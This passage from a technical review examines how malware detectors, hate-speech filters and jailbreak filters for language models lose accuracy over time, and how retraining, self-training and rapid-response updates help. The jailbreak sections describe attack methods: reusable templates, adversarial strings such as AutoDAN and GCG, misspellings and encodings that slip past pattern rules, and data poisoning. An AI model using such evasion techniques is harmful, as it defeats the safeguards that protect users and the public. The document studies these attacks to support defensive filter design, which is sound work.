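Doubtful labels could also explain the decay. To check this, Haque and colleagues built versions of the data in which every malicious app had been flagged by the same number of antivirus engines, from four to 13. With ten engines, LightGBM's F1 still dropped from 0.86 in the same-period test to 0.20 in the near test and 0.16 in the far one. The decline was about as steep as with four engines, so doubtful labels are unlikely to be its main cause.

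They also ran the four detectors on API Graph, an older collection that covers 2012 to 2018. The drift looks much milder there, but from a different starting point, with LightGBM's F1 going from 0.86 to 0.67 in the near test and 0.68 in the far one. The API Graph detectors were trained on 2012 data and given their "same-period" test on 2013 data, by which time some decay had probably set in, and LightGBM already missed 22% of malware. In the near test it missed almost the same share on both datasets, 48% on API Graph and 51% on LAMDA. The gap was clear only in the far test, where it missed 45% on API Graph and 64% on LAMDA.

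### What retraining restores

In the 2018 study, Pendlebury and colleagues also measured how much refreshing the training data helps. At the end of each test month, they labelled some of that month's apps, added them to the training data and retrained the detector. They chose the apps whose classifications were least certain, a strategy known as active learning.

| Apps labelled each month | Labels over two years | Drebin (AUT) | MaMaDroid (AUT) |
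|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 25% | 17,989 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Labelling 709 well-chosen apps gave Drebin just over half of the improvement it got from labelling every app, and labelling more than 25% of the apps gave no further improvement. Even with every app labelled, Drebin scored well below the 0.91 it reached on shuffled data, because it was still tested on each month's apps before training on any of them.

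These budgets are small compared with what a large app store would need. In *DRMD*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2025) cite earlier estimates that up to 10,000 new apps reach Google's store each day, while an average company can review about 80 a day by hand. Eighty out of 10,000 is 0.8%, close to the table's 1% row. But 80 reviews a day is about 2,400 a month, far more than the 30 in that row, and the experiment can't show whether the share or the number of labels matters more.

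A detector can also leave apps unclassified when its confidence is low, so that a person can review them. In the 2018 study, this raised Drebin's AUT from 0.58 to 0.72 but put 10,283 apps in quarantine over two years, about one in seven. It lowered MaMaDroid's AUT from 0.32 to 0.28. The method helps only if a detector is less confident when it is wrong, and a stale detector may be highly confident but wrong about malware that resembles nothing in its training data. Active learning has the same weakness because it also relies on the detector's uncertainty.

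McFadden's group trained a detector to make this choice itself, using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties. The detector could label an app as harmless or as malware, or withhold a verdict. The penalty for withholding was small when the verdict would have been wrong and large when it would have been right. The rewards also gave more weight to malware and to recent apps.

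They tested a version without this built-in option on Drebin's features, with fixed monthly budgets for labelling and withholding. On apps from 2014 to 2018, 50 labels a month raised its AUT from 0.58 to 0.71, but 400 a month raised it only to 0.73. The best conventionally trained detector rose from 0.53 to 0.70 with 50 labels a month and to 0.82 with 400. The new method therefore scored higher with 50 labels or none, but much lower with 400. For both methods, the first 50 labels raised AUT by more than the gap between the methods at any of these budgets.

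Withholding 400 verdicts a month without retraining raised the AUT from 0.58 to 0.63 on these apps, and from 0.61 to 0.75 on a newer set from 2021 to 2023. The 400 withheld verdicts were roughly a tenth of the monthly total in each set. Part of the gain comes from leaving the hardest apps out of the score, and someone still has to examine them.

### Retraining only when something changes

Retraining every month wastes effort if nothing has changed. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compares three policies: never retraining, retraining on every new batch of 50 apps, and retraining only when an alarm detects a change in the apps' features. One of the alarms tested learns a boundary around a batch of apps and counts how many apps in later batches fall outside it. The system retrains if the ratio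 of apps outside the boundary to apps inside it shifts by more than a set amount.

Without retraining, the best of four types of classifier was right 84% of the time on average. With constant retraining, the worst reached 93% and the best 97%. Retraining in response to alarms was only slightly less accurate than constant retraining and required substantially fewer retrained models.

The setting was easier than a real deployment in several ways. The classifiers only had to tell malware families apart, not separate malware from harmless apps. Each retraining used the first 30 apps of a batch, with correct labels available immediately. The authors also tuned the classifiers on the test data, because they had too few apps for a separate tuning set, and they describe the results as an upper bound. The experiment supports using alarms to decide when to retrain, but retraining still requires labels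 even if the alarm does not.

A method that adapts well to one archive may also fail on another. When Haque and colleagues tested CADE, an existing method for adapting to drift, its F1 was 0.89 on API Graph but 0.44 on LAMDA, where it missed 47% of malware and flagged 17% of harmless apps.

### Labels that arrive late

All of these tests overstate the benefit of retraining because they use labels that had years to settle. Pendlebury and colleagues ended the data for their 2018 study in December 2016, partly because earlier research had found that antivirus verdicts take about a year to become stable. Their simulated company receives apps in chronological order, but it retrains at the end of each month with settled verdicts that a real company would not have yet.

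For 78% of LAMDA's malicious apps from 2013, the number of antivirus engines flagging the app rose by more than half between AndroZoo's record and a later check. Some apps first labelled malicious now count as harmless, including 5.2% of those from 2017, although the figure was below 1% in most years.

In payment fraud, label delay can distort both the measurements of a detector's performance and its retraining. A bank's investigators usually check flagged payments within days, but the bank learns of unflagged fraud only when cardholders dispute the payments.

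Suppose a bank handles 100,000 card payments in a week, of which 200 are fraudulent. Its fraud detector flags 500 payments, and investigators confirm that 120 of them are fraud. The other 80 frauds go through. Cardholders dispute 20 of these within two weeks and another 50 within three months, and they never notice the last 10.

| When the bank measures | Frauds it knows about | Apparent true-positive rate |
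|---|---:|---:|
| After a few days | 120 | 100% |
| After two weeks | 140 | 86% |
| After three months | 190 | 63% |
| With perfect knowledge | 200 | 60% |

If the bank plots the true-positive rate by week, the line can rise towards the present even while the detector is getting worse.

Retraining on such labels can reinforce the detector's errors. Two weeks after the payments, 60 frauds are still labeled harmless, and the detector missed all of them. If all 80 missed frauds used a new method, 60 of its 80 cases are labeled harmless in the new training data, so the detector learns to keep missing it.

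Waiting three months fixes most of the labels, but then the newest training example is three months old. The bank could instead train only on recent payments that investigators have checked. This avoids false labels, but the detector flagged those payments, so they include little of the fraud it misses. Checking a random sample of unflagged payments would remove that bias, but it would be expensive. Only 80 of the 99,500 unflagged payments are fraudulent, so 1,000 checks would find fewer than one fraudulent payment on average.

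A company makes the same mistake as the bank if it treats every unreported prompt as harmless when retraining its guard classifier. Some jailbreak filters retrain on their own verdicts, an approach that depends even more on what the filter already recognises.

### What archives leave out

Time-ordered tests need accurate dates. Pendlebury's group compared AndroZoo's dates for 25,000 apps with the dates on which VirusTotal first recorded them, and found that they matched. Berruz Chungata and colleagues used a less reliable date, that of each app's last modification. The earliest date is 28 or 29 February 2008 in four of the five malware families and 1 January 2005 in the fifth. The first Android phone went on sale in October 2008, so at least some of the apps are out of order.

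Archives also tend to omit difficult cases. The TESSERACT and LAMDA studies count an app as malware if at least four antivirus engines flag it and as harmless if none do. They discard apps flagged by one to three engines, which made up about 13% of AndroZoo at the time of the first TESSERACT study and 9% at the time of its extension. A deployed detector has to judge these apps too, and they are probably harder to classify than the rest.

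The largest gap is malware that no antivirus engine has ever recognised. The archive lists it as harmless, so missing it counts as a correct answer and catching it counts as a false alarm. Retraining on the archive then teaches a detector to let it through. Nobody can estimate the amount of this malware from the archive, because every label comes from the same engines. An estimate would require people to examine a random sample of the "harmless" apps by hand, and they might miss some malware too.

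## Tests of hate-speech filters and word lists over time

Hate speech is abuse aimed at people because they belong to a group, such as a religion or an ethnicity. Online services look for it with word lists and classifiers trained on labelled posts. Both go out of date, as malware detectors do, but much of the change in language comes from ordinary speakers who aren't trying to evade detection.

### How language outruns a list

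Word lists go out of date as people invent new insults and give old words new meanings. A list from 2019 cannot include "covidiot", a word from 2020 for someone who ignored pandemic advice. "Gammon", a kind of ham, became a political insult, and *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) uses it to show how several changes can happen to one word at once. A list that includes "gammon" to catch the insult also flags recipes.

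Other words stop being insults, at least when some people use them. "Queer" was long a slur, but many people now use it to describe themselves. It appears in the subtitle of *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026), which collects 118 terms related to queer communities. A filter that still treats the word as a slur will block the people it is supposed to protect.

Writers also disguise words. They insert punctuation, as in "nas.ty", or post a snowflake emoji instead of calling someone a snowflake. Chinese reviewers use coded phrases like the one in the title of *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026). *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini, 2025) reports that in 2016 users of the forum 4chan replaced slurs with the names of technology companies. Adding "Google" to a word list in response would have caused false alarms far worse than the missed slurs.

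Events change who is attacked. In 2015, for example, contestants on an Australian cooking show became targets of abuse on Twitter.

### Comments on a German newspaper's website

Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, studied 256,173 comments that readers submitted to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. Moderators checked each comment before publication and rejected 16,850 of them. The data include these rejected comments, which researchers cannot collect from public pages.

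The study trained one classifier on comments from the first 12 months of a 20-month period and a control classifier on the same number of comments from all 20 months. It tested both on the same comments from the last eight months, none of which were in either training set. The F1 scores below appear to be averages over acceptable and abusive comments.

| Test month | Older training data (F1) | Training data from whole period (F1) | Gap |
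|---|---:|---:|---:|
| November 2019 | 0.655 | 0.693 | 0.038 |
| December 2019 | 0.621 | 0.672 | 0.051 |
| January 2020 | 0.641 | 0.651 | 0.010 |
| February 2020 | 0.593 | 0.636 | 0.043 |
| March 2020 | 0.525 | 0.642 | 0.117 |
| April 2020 | 0.532 | 0.617 | 0.085 |
| May 2020 | 0.537 | 0.624 | 0.087 |
| June 2020 | 0.473 | 0.572 | 0.099 |

Justen and colleagues describe a gap that grows as the training data ages, but the monthly figures look more like a single jump. The gap averaged 0.036 from November to February and 0.097 from March to June, when the COVID-19 pandemic dominated the news. The stem "corona" appeared 123 times in comments from January and February and 3,019 times in comments from March and April. Other frequent new words included the German for "mask requirement" and the name of the virologist Christian Drosten.

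The first column would be misleading by itself, because about two thirds of the older classifier's fall between November and June also occurred in the control. Later comments may have been harder to judge, or the control may have been partly stale too, since only a third of its training data came from the test period. The newspaper's moderators may also have changed their standards during the pandemic, which can't be separated from a change in language in this data.

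In a second test, the researchers divided the archive into five blocks of four months, trained a classifier on each and tested it on the others. F1 dropped by as much as 0.31 when the test comments were newer than the training comments, but little or not at all when they were older. The researchers suggest that news coverage keeps referring to earlier stories, so its vocabulary accumulates.

*ParsHate* (2026) found a different result in Persian data. A model trained on posts from 2020 to early 2023 performed worse on posts from earlier years, going back to 2013. Training on all the years together gave steadier results. For a filter that screens only new posts, poor performance on old ones matters only if old topics return, but that possibility is a reason to be careful about deleting old examples whenever new ones arrive.

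### Five collections in four languages

In *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023) compared shuffled and time-ordered tests on five collections of social media posts. For the time-ordered tests, they trained classifiers on the earliest 70% of posts and tested them on the latest 15%, with the same share of abusive posts in each part. The table shows the best classifier they trained for each collection.

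| Collection | Period covered | F1, shuffled | F1, time-ordered | Abusive posts caught, shuffled | Abusive posts caught, time-ordered |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English, sexism and racism | 33 months | 0.88 | 0.75 | 84% | 40% |
| Italian, hate against immigrants, Roma and Muslims | 26 months | 0.75 | 0.65 | 50% | 31% |
| Spanish, hate speech | 10 months | 0.73 | 0.73 | 55% | 42% |
| English, general abuse | 10 days | 0.92 | 0.91 | 84% | 77% |
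| Chinese, sexism | 8 years | 0.78 | 0.77 | 64% | 75% |

F1 barely fell for three collections. One of them covers only ten days, which leaves little time for language to change. In Spanish, the classifier missed more hate speech but raised fewer false alarms, and the two changes nearly cancelled out in the average. A service that cares mainly about missed abuse would still have noticed the decline.

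The Chinese collection is the most interesting because it covers eight years. Its posts were found by searching for general terms such as "feminism" and "gender discrimination", and they concern a single kind of abuse. The test posts therefore covered much the same subjects as the training posts.

The 33-month English collection, by contrast, included posts found by searching for the cooking show's hashtag. Discussion of the show appeared mostly in the latest posts, so the classifier had hardly seen the contestants' names in training. It tended to miss insults against them unless the post also contained a word such as "girls". When Jin and colleagues removed words tied to particular topics, the gap between shuffled and time-ordered F1 narrowed from 0.129 to 0.097, but only because the shuffled score fell more than the time-ordered score, which dropped from 0.747 to 0.721.

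They also had a general language model, OpenAssistant, classify the same English posts without training it on any of them. Its F1 was higher on the latest posts than on the shuffled ones, 0.71 against 0.64, probably because the latest posts contained more swearing. Since the latest posts were not harder for this model, the trained classifier's decline was probably due to its old training examples. The trained classifier still scored 0.75 on the latest posts, so in 2023 a classifier trained on old posts could still outperform a general model.

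### Twenty language models and six years of posts

Di Bonaventura and colleagues ran two experiments on 20 models, including GPT-4o and dedicated moderation tools such as Google's Perspective. The first used 3,000 English Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. For most models, F1 on hateful posts fell over these years, while F1 on harmless posts rose. They attribute the drop to outdated word associations, such as linking "gammon" with ham.

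A change in the mixture of posts explains much of this pattern. One of the models, FLAN-T5-small, appears to have labelled every post harmless. If a share q of posts is harmless, such a model has a precision of q and a recall of 1 on them, so its F1 on harmless posts is

F1 = 2q / (1 + q).

Its score was 0.67 in 2017 and 0.83 in 2022, so q, the share of non-hateful posts in the sample, rose from about 50% to 71%. Having fewer hateful posts by itself lowers F1 on them. Given q, each model's approximate error rates can be calculated from its two F1 scores.

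| Model | F1 on hateful posts, 2017 and 2022 | True-positive rate, 2017 and 2022 | False-positive rate, 2017 and 2022 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| mT0-large | 0.50, 0.38 | 48%, 49% | 43%, 44% |
| GPT-4o | 0.76, 0.60 | 80%, 81% | 30%, 36% |
| FLAN-T5-xl | 0.75, 0.56 | 72%, 66% | 21%, 30% |

The error rates of mT0-large, the paper's example of the decline, hardly changed. GPT-4o caught the same share of hateful posts in both years but raised somewhat more false alarms. FLAN-T5-xl got worse on both measures. The 2017 scores are consistent with a sample of only about 120 posts, so the true-positive rates for that year could be off by ten percentage points or more.

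The experiment also provides little evidence about how a frozen model's performance changes over time. All known training cutoffs were in September 2021 or later, so most of the posts were older than the models.

The second experiment tested new words directly, using 341 pairs of sentences in which the second sentence replaces one word with a term that emerged between 2020 and 2023, such as "doomscrolling". Both sentences mean the same thing, so a model should give them the same verdict. Six of the 20 models changed their verdict on more than 10% of the pairs. GPT-4o did so on 9.4%, and Perspective on 2.9%. Some models never changed their verdict, but mostly because they gave every sentence the same label.

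These rates may overstate the effect of novelty, because the experiment did not test replacing the word with an ordinary synonym. Any rewording might change a model's classification. The rates were also broadly similar for words from 2020, 2021 and 2022, although newer words should have produced higher rates if unfamiliarity was the main problem.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues then asked whether a model's rank on four fixed hate-speech tests predicts its rank in the two experiments. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The published correlations run from −0.28 to −0.15 for the first experiment and from −0.31 to 0.19 for the second. On these figures, fixed tests would not help in choosing a filter that copes with changing language.

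However, the correlations don't match the scores in the same paper. Ranking the 20 models by their published F1 scores gives correlations of 0.66 to 0.75 with the first experiment and 0.57 to 0.68 with the second. The fixed tests therefore predicted the models' rankings in the two experiments fairly well, with some large exceptions. A version of RoBERTa trained on four rounds of deliberately difficult examples came first on one fixed test, HateCheck, but ninth on the dated Reddit posts. GPT-4o came fifth on HateCheck and first on the Reddit posts.

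### Adding words to a list

Ali and colleagues tried to refresh a word list semi-automatically. They merged six public lists and removed words that are mostly used harmlessly, such as "India", which one of the lists included as a slur. This left 749 words. A program then searched social media posts for other words that occur in similar contexts, and people reviewed its suggestions and rejected 36%. The longest resulting list had 1,433 words.

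With the longer list, one type of classifier caught 93% of hateful tweets instead of 74%, and its overall accuracy rose from 79% to 85%. The original list therefore had gaps, but the missing words may have been old ones. The paper also reports that the accuracy of earlier classifiers fell from 90% to 76% on a newer dataset, and attributes the drop to changing language. Different teams built the two datasets, using different collection methods and labels, so the drop does not measure decay over time.

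The method also adds words without removing any, and new entries can cause false alarms. In a comparison with a commercial filter, the paper counts "typical sigma behavior" among the hateful posts that only its own system caught, though the phrase could easily be a joke. The system missed a post that called people "xenophobes and halfwits" because neither word was on its list.

### A list with senses and dates

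A more informative list would record what each word means and when people used it. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, built a small English lexicon of this kind. They merged nine lists into 21,263 entries and looked up the definitions in Wiktionary, an online dictionary. They kept words that had at least one neutral and one derogatory sense and appeared at least four times in each of two archives. One archive holds American newspapers from 1770 to 1964, and the other holds online posts from 2001 to 2024, mostly from extremist forums. After they removed very common words and those with more than 30 definitions, 2,503 words remained.

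The researchers then gave a small language model each word's definitions without the word, so that its modern associations with the word could not influence it. This step kept 522 words whose definitions included both an offensive and a harmless meaning. Two versions of Google's Gemini 3 judged each of these words twice, once in the role of an early twentieth-century linguist and once as a modern one. A word became a candidate if the two judgments differed on whether it was offensive. The researchers ran each version ten times and kept the 23 words that both versions had flagged at least once. After reading the definitions and up to ten examples per archive, they removed four words, including "troll" and "yahoo".

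The final lexicon has 19 words. These are three of its milder entries:

| Word | Neutral sense | Derogatory sense | Uses in newspapers, 1770–1964 | Uses in online posts, 2001–2024 |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| snowflake | a crystal of snow | an over-sensitive person | 10,836 | 1,923 |
| karen | a given name | an entitled, demanding white woman | 6,032 | 1,131 |
| shill | an accomplice who poses as a gambling customer | a covertly paid promoter | 338 | 1,115 |

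With an entry like this, a moderation system could check a matched term's meaning before judging the post. Testers could also use the neutral senses to measure false alarms, for example on posts about snow.

The lexicon's dates are less useful than its senses. The dates show that a word was in use in each period, but the counts combine all its meanings, so most uses of "karen" may be people's names. The lexicon doesn't record when a derogatory sense began. Wiktionary's dated quotations could help, but Franzese and colleagues found them too sparse to rely on. An operator would also want to know when somebody last checked each sense.

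The selection process was unstable. Two runs of the same model shared only about 20% of their words on average, and runs of different models about 5%. As a check, the researchers tracked five words they already knew had changed meaning, and all five reached the final list. One of these was "snowflake", which the prompt for the historical role had named as an example of a harmless word, so its inclusion is weak evidence that the process works.

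All 19 words moved from neutral to derogatory. The paper attributes this to the newspapers, which rarely printed slurs, and leaves reclaimed words to future work. A list meant for moderation would also need reclaimed words, because they are the entries most likely to be obsolete.

### Can language models replace word lists?

A language model might recognise a new term from its context, without a word list. *How do Language Models Generate Slang* (2025) describes earlier work in which GPT-4, given no training examples for the task, detected slang about as well as smaller classifiers trained for it.

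The best recent test concerns drug slang rather than hate speech. Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, compared six word lists with GPT-4, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One task was to find tweets in which "smack" meant heroin. Only 28 of the 5,895 tweets containing the word were about opioids, so a list that included "smack" would raise 5,867 false alarms. GPT-5 found 25 of the 28 and raised five false alarms, all on tweets that the human labeller had marked as unclear.

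To imitate new slang, the researchers took 80 tweets about opioids and 80 others and replaced the ambiguous words with the names of Pokémon characters. A US Drug Enforcement Administration list had caught at least 95% of the original opioid tweets but caught only 10% of the altered ones. The models caught 59% on average, and 98% of their flags were correct. Any list would fail this test because nobody had added the invented terms, so the models' result is more informative. They still missed two in five, though a real new term might be easier to recognise than the name of a cartoon character.

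The lists did have one advantage, which was precision. On tweets that the researchers had not selected by keyword, four of the six lists had higher precision than any of the models, but the lists caught only 5% to 39% of the tweets about opioids, while the models caught 69% to 97%. A list of unambiguous terms can therefore find some relevant tweets reliably, but it will miss many others.

Cost is another reason to keep lists. *From Utterances to Networks* (2026) tracks slang across roughly 100 million Reddit posts and considers only small, open models because of the expense. Its pipeline uses a glossary to choose which posts the model processes, then uses it again to delete terms the model made up.

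Labelled examples also remain useful. *ParsHate* found that, without training examples, GPT-5 scored an average F1 of 0.68 on Persian hate speech, compared with 0.50 and 0.53 for two open models. Training the open models on labelled posts improved them greatly. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* found that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught the most Chinese reviews written in coded language, while a small Qwen model had the highest precision.

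Reference data can also describe coded language in general instead of listing specific terms. *IYKYK* (2025) cites an experiment on dogwhistles, which are coded phrases that insiders understand and outsiders miss. A language model explained them better when its prompt included a definition of "dogwhistle". *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) gave three models a list of ways people disguise meaning. On 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, this produced the best overall results of the approaches tested, mainly because the models missed less. Methods of disguise probably change more slowly than the disguised words, but the study has not yet tested the list on posts from a later period.

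## Tests of jailbreak filters over time

A jailbreak filter is a guard classifier trained to recognise jailbreaks. People who write jailbreaks want to evade detection, as malware authors do, but they can change an attack just by rewording it. To measure how quickly filters go out of date as attacks change, Piet and colleagues put together a collection of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, each labelled with its date.

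### Turning votes into traffic

The collection has about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts come from WildChat, a record of conversations between the public and a chatbot. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakHub, a dataset gathered from forums such as Reddit and Discord. Its labels were too unreliable to use directly, so the researchers sorted the prompts again and kept about a third.

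Another 3,000 jailbreaks come from the voting website JailbreakChat. The researchers found 188 archived copies of the site, containing 76 jailbreaks that fitted the study. The copies record votes but not how often people used each jailbreak, so the researchers simulated use by drawing ten jailbreaks for each day.

On average, half of the draws imitated novices, who favor well-known jailbreaks and choose each with a probability proportional to its net votes (upvotes minus downvotes). The other half imitated experienced users, who follow trends and choose in proportion to how fast the net votes are rising. Suppose jailbreak A has 300 net votes and gains 2 a day, while B has 100 and gains 8 a day. A novice picks A 75% of the time and an experienced user picks it 20% of the time, so A accounts for 47.5% of the draws.

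Each jailbreak on the site was a template with a gap for a harmful request. The researchers filled the gap with a different request each time, so that a detector couldn't succeed by memorising requests.

The rise in missed jailbreaks from 0.2% to 5.5%, mentioned in the first section, came from a small language model trained on the first month of this data and then frozen. That rise is mild compared with the malware detectors' decline, but the test lasted only nine months. Drebin's score held steady for that long before it fell by more than half.

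### Retraining on the filter's own labels

Labelling every new prompt by hand would cost too much, so Piet and colleagues tried self-training, in which a classifier learns from labels it assigned itself. The loop has four steps:

1. People label the first month of prompts, and the researchers train the detector on them.
2. For the next week, the detector labels every prompt that arrives.
3. The researchers add these prompts to the training data and treat the detector's labels as correct.
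4. They retrain the detector on everything collected so far, use the new version for the following week, and return to step 2.

Retraining a detector on its own labels can work if attacks change gradually. Suppose the detector flags prompts that score at least 50 out of 100, and a new jailbreak that shares some phrases with old ones scores 70. The detector labels it harmful and learns its unfamiliar phrases. A later jailbreak that uses only those phrases might have scored 40 before the retraining but now scores 60. If the later jailbreak had arrived first, the detector would have labelled it harmless and learned to let it through, like the bank that trains on undisputed fraud.

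The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught after the first month.

| Retraining | Caught at a 1% false-positive rate | Caught at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Weekly, human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Weekly, the detector's own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

At the stricter setting, self-training cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4.2% to 0.3% and matched human labelling. Retraining once a month was enough to catch 99.7% of jailbreaks in the last month of data.

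### Where self-training fails

The self-training loop depends on good labels at the start. When the researchers began with one week of human labels instead of a month, the detector could not reach a 0.1% false-positive rate at all. At higher false-positive rates, its results depended on how often they retrained it.

| Retraining | Own labels, 1% false positives | Own labels, 0.3% false positives | Human labels, 0.3% false positives |
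|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 98.0% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Weekly | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| Monthly | 96.7% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| Every two months | 96.3% | 95.5% | 99.6% |

At a 1% false-positive rate, weekly self-training did worse than leaving the detector alone, catching 97.5% of jailbreaks instead of 98.0%. That difference is at most 20 jailbreaks and comes from a single run. Across ten repeats of the main experiment, the result without retraining was uncertain by two percentage points. At a 0.3% false-positive rate, weekly self-training still helped. The gap between self-training and human labels is more reliable because it appears at both rates and at every retraining interval.

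To save computing time, the researchers also tried retraining only on the half of each week's prompts that the detector was least sure about, again starting from a month of labels. The share of jailbreaks caught fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, slightly below the result without retraining. Choosing uncertain cases worked well in the malware studies because the experiment supplied correct labels for them. Here the detector labelled those cases itself, and it is most likely to mislabel the ones it is unsure about.

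The type of detector also matters. One version froze the language model and trained only a small classifier on top of it, much like an activation probe. Self-training lowered the share it caught from 96.4% to 95.6%, while human labels raised it to 99.9%. The experiment gives little support for self-training probes, though it was also a single run.

### Judging a prompt by its effect

A second detector from the same study tests what a prompt does rather than how it is worded. A moderation classifier from OpenAI first checks the model's answer, and the process stops if the answer is harmless. Otherwise, a small language model separates the jailbreak template from the harmful request, which it did correctly 95% of the time. The system then puts ten other harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm, into the template one at a time and sends each resulting prompt to a test model. If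 the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the system classifies the original prompt as a jailbreak.

Counting kinds of harm prevents the common mistake of classifying a prompt as a reusable jailbreak when it produces the same harm every time. For example, a long violent story may lead the test model to continue the story regardless of which request the system inserts. The ten answers are then all harmful but show only one kind of harm, so the system correctly concludes that the prompt is not reusable.

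At a 1% false-positive rate, this detector caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer, and 81.5% of all attempts. The self-trained detector caught 99.8% of all attempts, but it did worse than this detector on two automated attack methods that were not in the dataset. These methods search for odd strings of text that get past a model's training.

| Unseen attack method | Caught by effect | Caught by the self-trained detector |
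|---|---:|---:|
| AutoDAN | 51% | 10% |
| GCG | 79% | 14% |

These figures count only prompts that produced harmful answers. The effect-based detector still missed many of them, because it had difficulty separating the template from the request when part of the prompt was nonsense.

Checking each suspicious answer takes eleven more language model calls, so the method suits investigation better than instant blocking. Analysts could use it to find new kinds of jailbreak and add them to the ordinary detector's training data. On the main dataset, using both detectors raised the share of jailbreaks caught only from 99.8% to 99.9%, and raised the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.1%.

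Piet and colleagues report that the effect-based detector's performance stayed constant over the ten months. It doesn't learn from labelled jailbreaks, so it has no training set to go out of date. But it relies on a moderation classifier, ten stored requests, a test model and three example jailbreaks that show a language model how to separate template from request, and any of these could become stale. For example, a jailbreak that works on a new commercial model may fail on an old test model, and the detector would miss it.

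### Limits of the 2023 data

The study covers single-message jailbreaks from 2023 that people wrote by hand and that work with many different requests. The researchers left out attacks that unfold over a conversation and discarded more than a thousand role-play prompts written for a single purpose. The excluded attacks may change at a different speed.

The simulated traffic is also repetitive, because the 3,000 draws from JailbreakChat used only 74 templates, each appearing about 40 times on average. Once a detector recognises a template, the other copies are easy to catch. Real users do copy popular jailbreaks, but nobody knows whether they do so this often.

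Jailbreaks also make up about one in six prompts in the dataset, far more than in most services, which makes self-training look safer than it may be. With 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, a detector that catches 99.7% of jailbreaks at a 0.1% false-positive rate produces about 3,890 correct "jailbreak" labels and 20 wrong ones. In the purchasing service from the first section, where 1,000 prompts in a million are harmful, the same detector would produce 997 correct labels and 999 wrong ones, so about half of the new "jailbreaks" in its training data would be harmless.

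Finally, the study assumes that attackers neither know about the detector nor try to evade it. In use, they would abandon the templates it blocks and share the ones it misses, which self-training labels as harmless. They could also poison the training data. The results therefore show that self-training can follow slow changes in jailbreak prompts, but not that it can keep up with attackers who deliberately evade it.

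### Updating a filter from one example

A company that discovers a new jailbreak may have only one example of it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether one example is enough to update a filter. They gave the example to a language model, which summarised the jailbreak's strategy and applied it to other harmful requests. They updated five defences with up to 1,000 of these variants per strategy.

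| Defence | How it uses the attacks |
|---|---|
| Pattern rules | A language model writes a text pattern for each attack, and the filter blocks any prompt that matches one |
| Fine-tuned guard | The guard classifier retrains on the attacks and on harmless prompts |
| Embedding classifier | A simple classifier learns from lists of numbers that represent each prompt's meaning |
| Guard with examples | The guard classifier sees the five most similar stored attacks next to each new prompt |
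| Defensive suffix | The system adds a reminder to the prompt, written by a language model to stop similar attacks |

The tests used six attack strategies and three language models. For each strategy, the researchers also prepared an altered version that was new to the defences. Some altered versions misspelled sensitive words or encoded the request differently, and others added another persuasive trick.

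With one example per strategy, the fine-tuned guard cut the attack success rate by 99.6% for strategies it had seen and by 93.6% for the altered versions. Pattern rules cut the rate for seen strategies to less than a fifteenth of its original level, but they lost much more of their effect on the altered versions than the guard did. All five defences refused more harmless prompts than before, and the increase was smallest for the fine-tuned guard.

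This result depended on the variants. When the guard retrained only on the original examples, about 12% of seen and altered attacks succeeded. With 1,000 variants per strategy, this fell to about 1.3%. The same variants only halved the attack success rate against pattern rules.

Peng and colleagues did not test why the pattern rules generalised worse. The likely reason is that patterns match characters, so a misspelling or a new encoding can defeat many of them at once. A guard classifier starts out as a language model, so it already has some ability to recognise different wordings of the same idea. The procedure also favoured narrow patterns, because it rejected any that matched a harmless prompt in a stored set.

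Generated variants can also introduce errors. In one published example, the variant no longer contained the harmful request, only a question about how to build a device that would warn a community of an emergency. A guard trained on this variant as an attack may learn to block similar harmless questions.

The attacks in this experiment had no dates, and the altered versions were fixed in advance, so nobody was adapting their attacks to the updated filter. The approach also assumes that someone notices the attack in time. Peng and colleagues point out that quick updates give less protection when a single answer could cause serious harm.

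### How Anthropic updates its filters

In 2025, Anthropic adopted this method for the filters that stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets a goal of strengthening the filters within days to weeks of discovering a jailbreak. The company pays outside researchers who report jailbreaks and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets. It also runs slower, more accurate classifiers on stored conversations to find attacks the real-time filters missed.

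Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a time-ordered test of the method. The test split about 16,000 prompts from red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, into an earlier and a later half. Training on variants of the earlier attacks lowered the success rate of the later ones from 11% to 0.53%. This is better evidence than a test with prepared alterations, since real people wrote the later attacks. But those people were attacking the old filter, and some may have kept using methods from the first half.

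The update also caused more false alarms. The filter blocked 21.5% of one set of advanced biology questions, up from 17.9%. Anthropic expects that adding harmless biology examples would reduce these false alarms.

Retraining accounts for little of the delay. Building a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but deployment could take days. Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers within 1 to 10 days, but needs weeks to months when an attack requires a new design. It expected a highly effective public jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. If each fix took five days and no two jailbreaks overlapped, that limit would allow one such jailbreak every 25 to 50 days.

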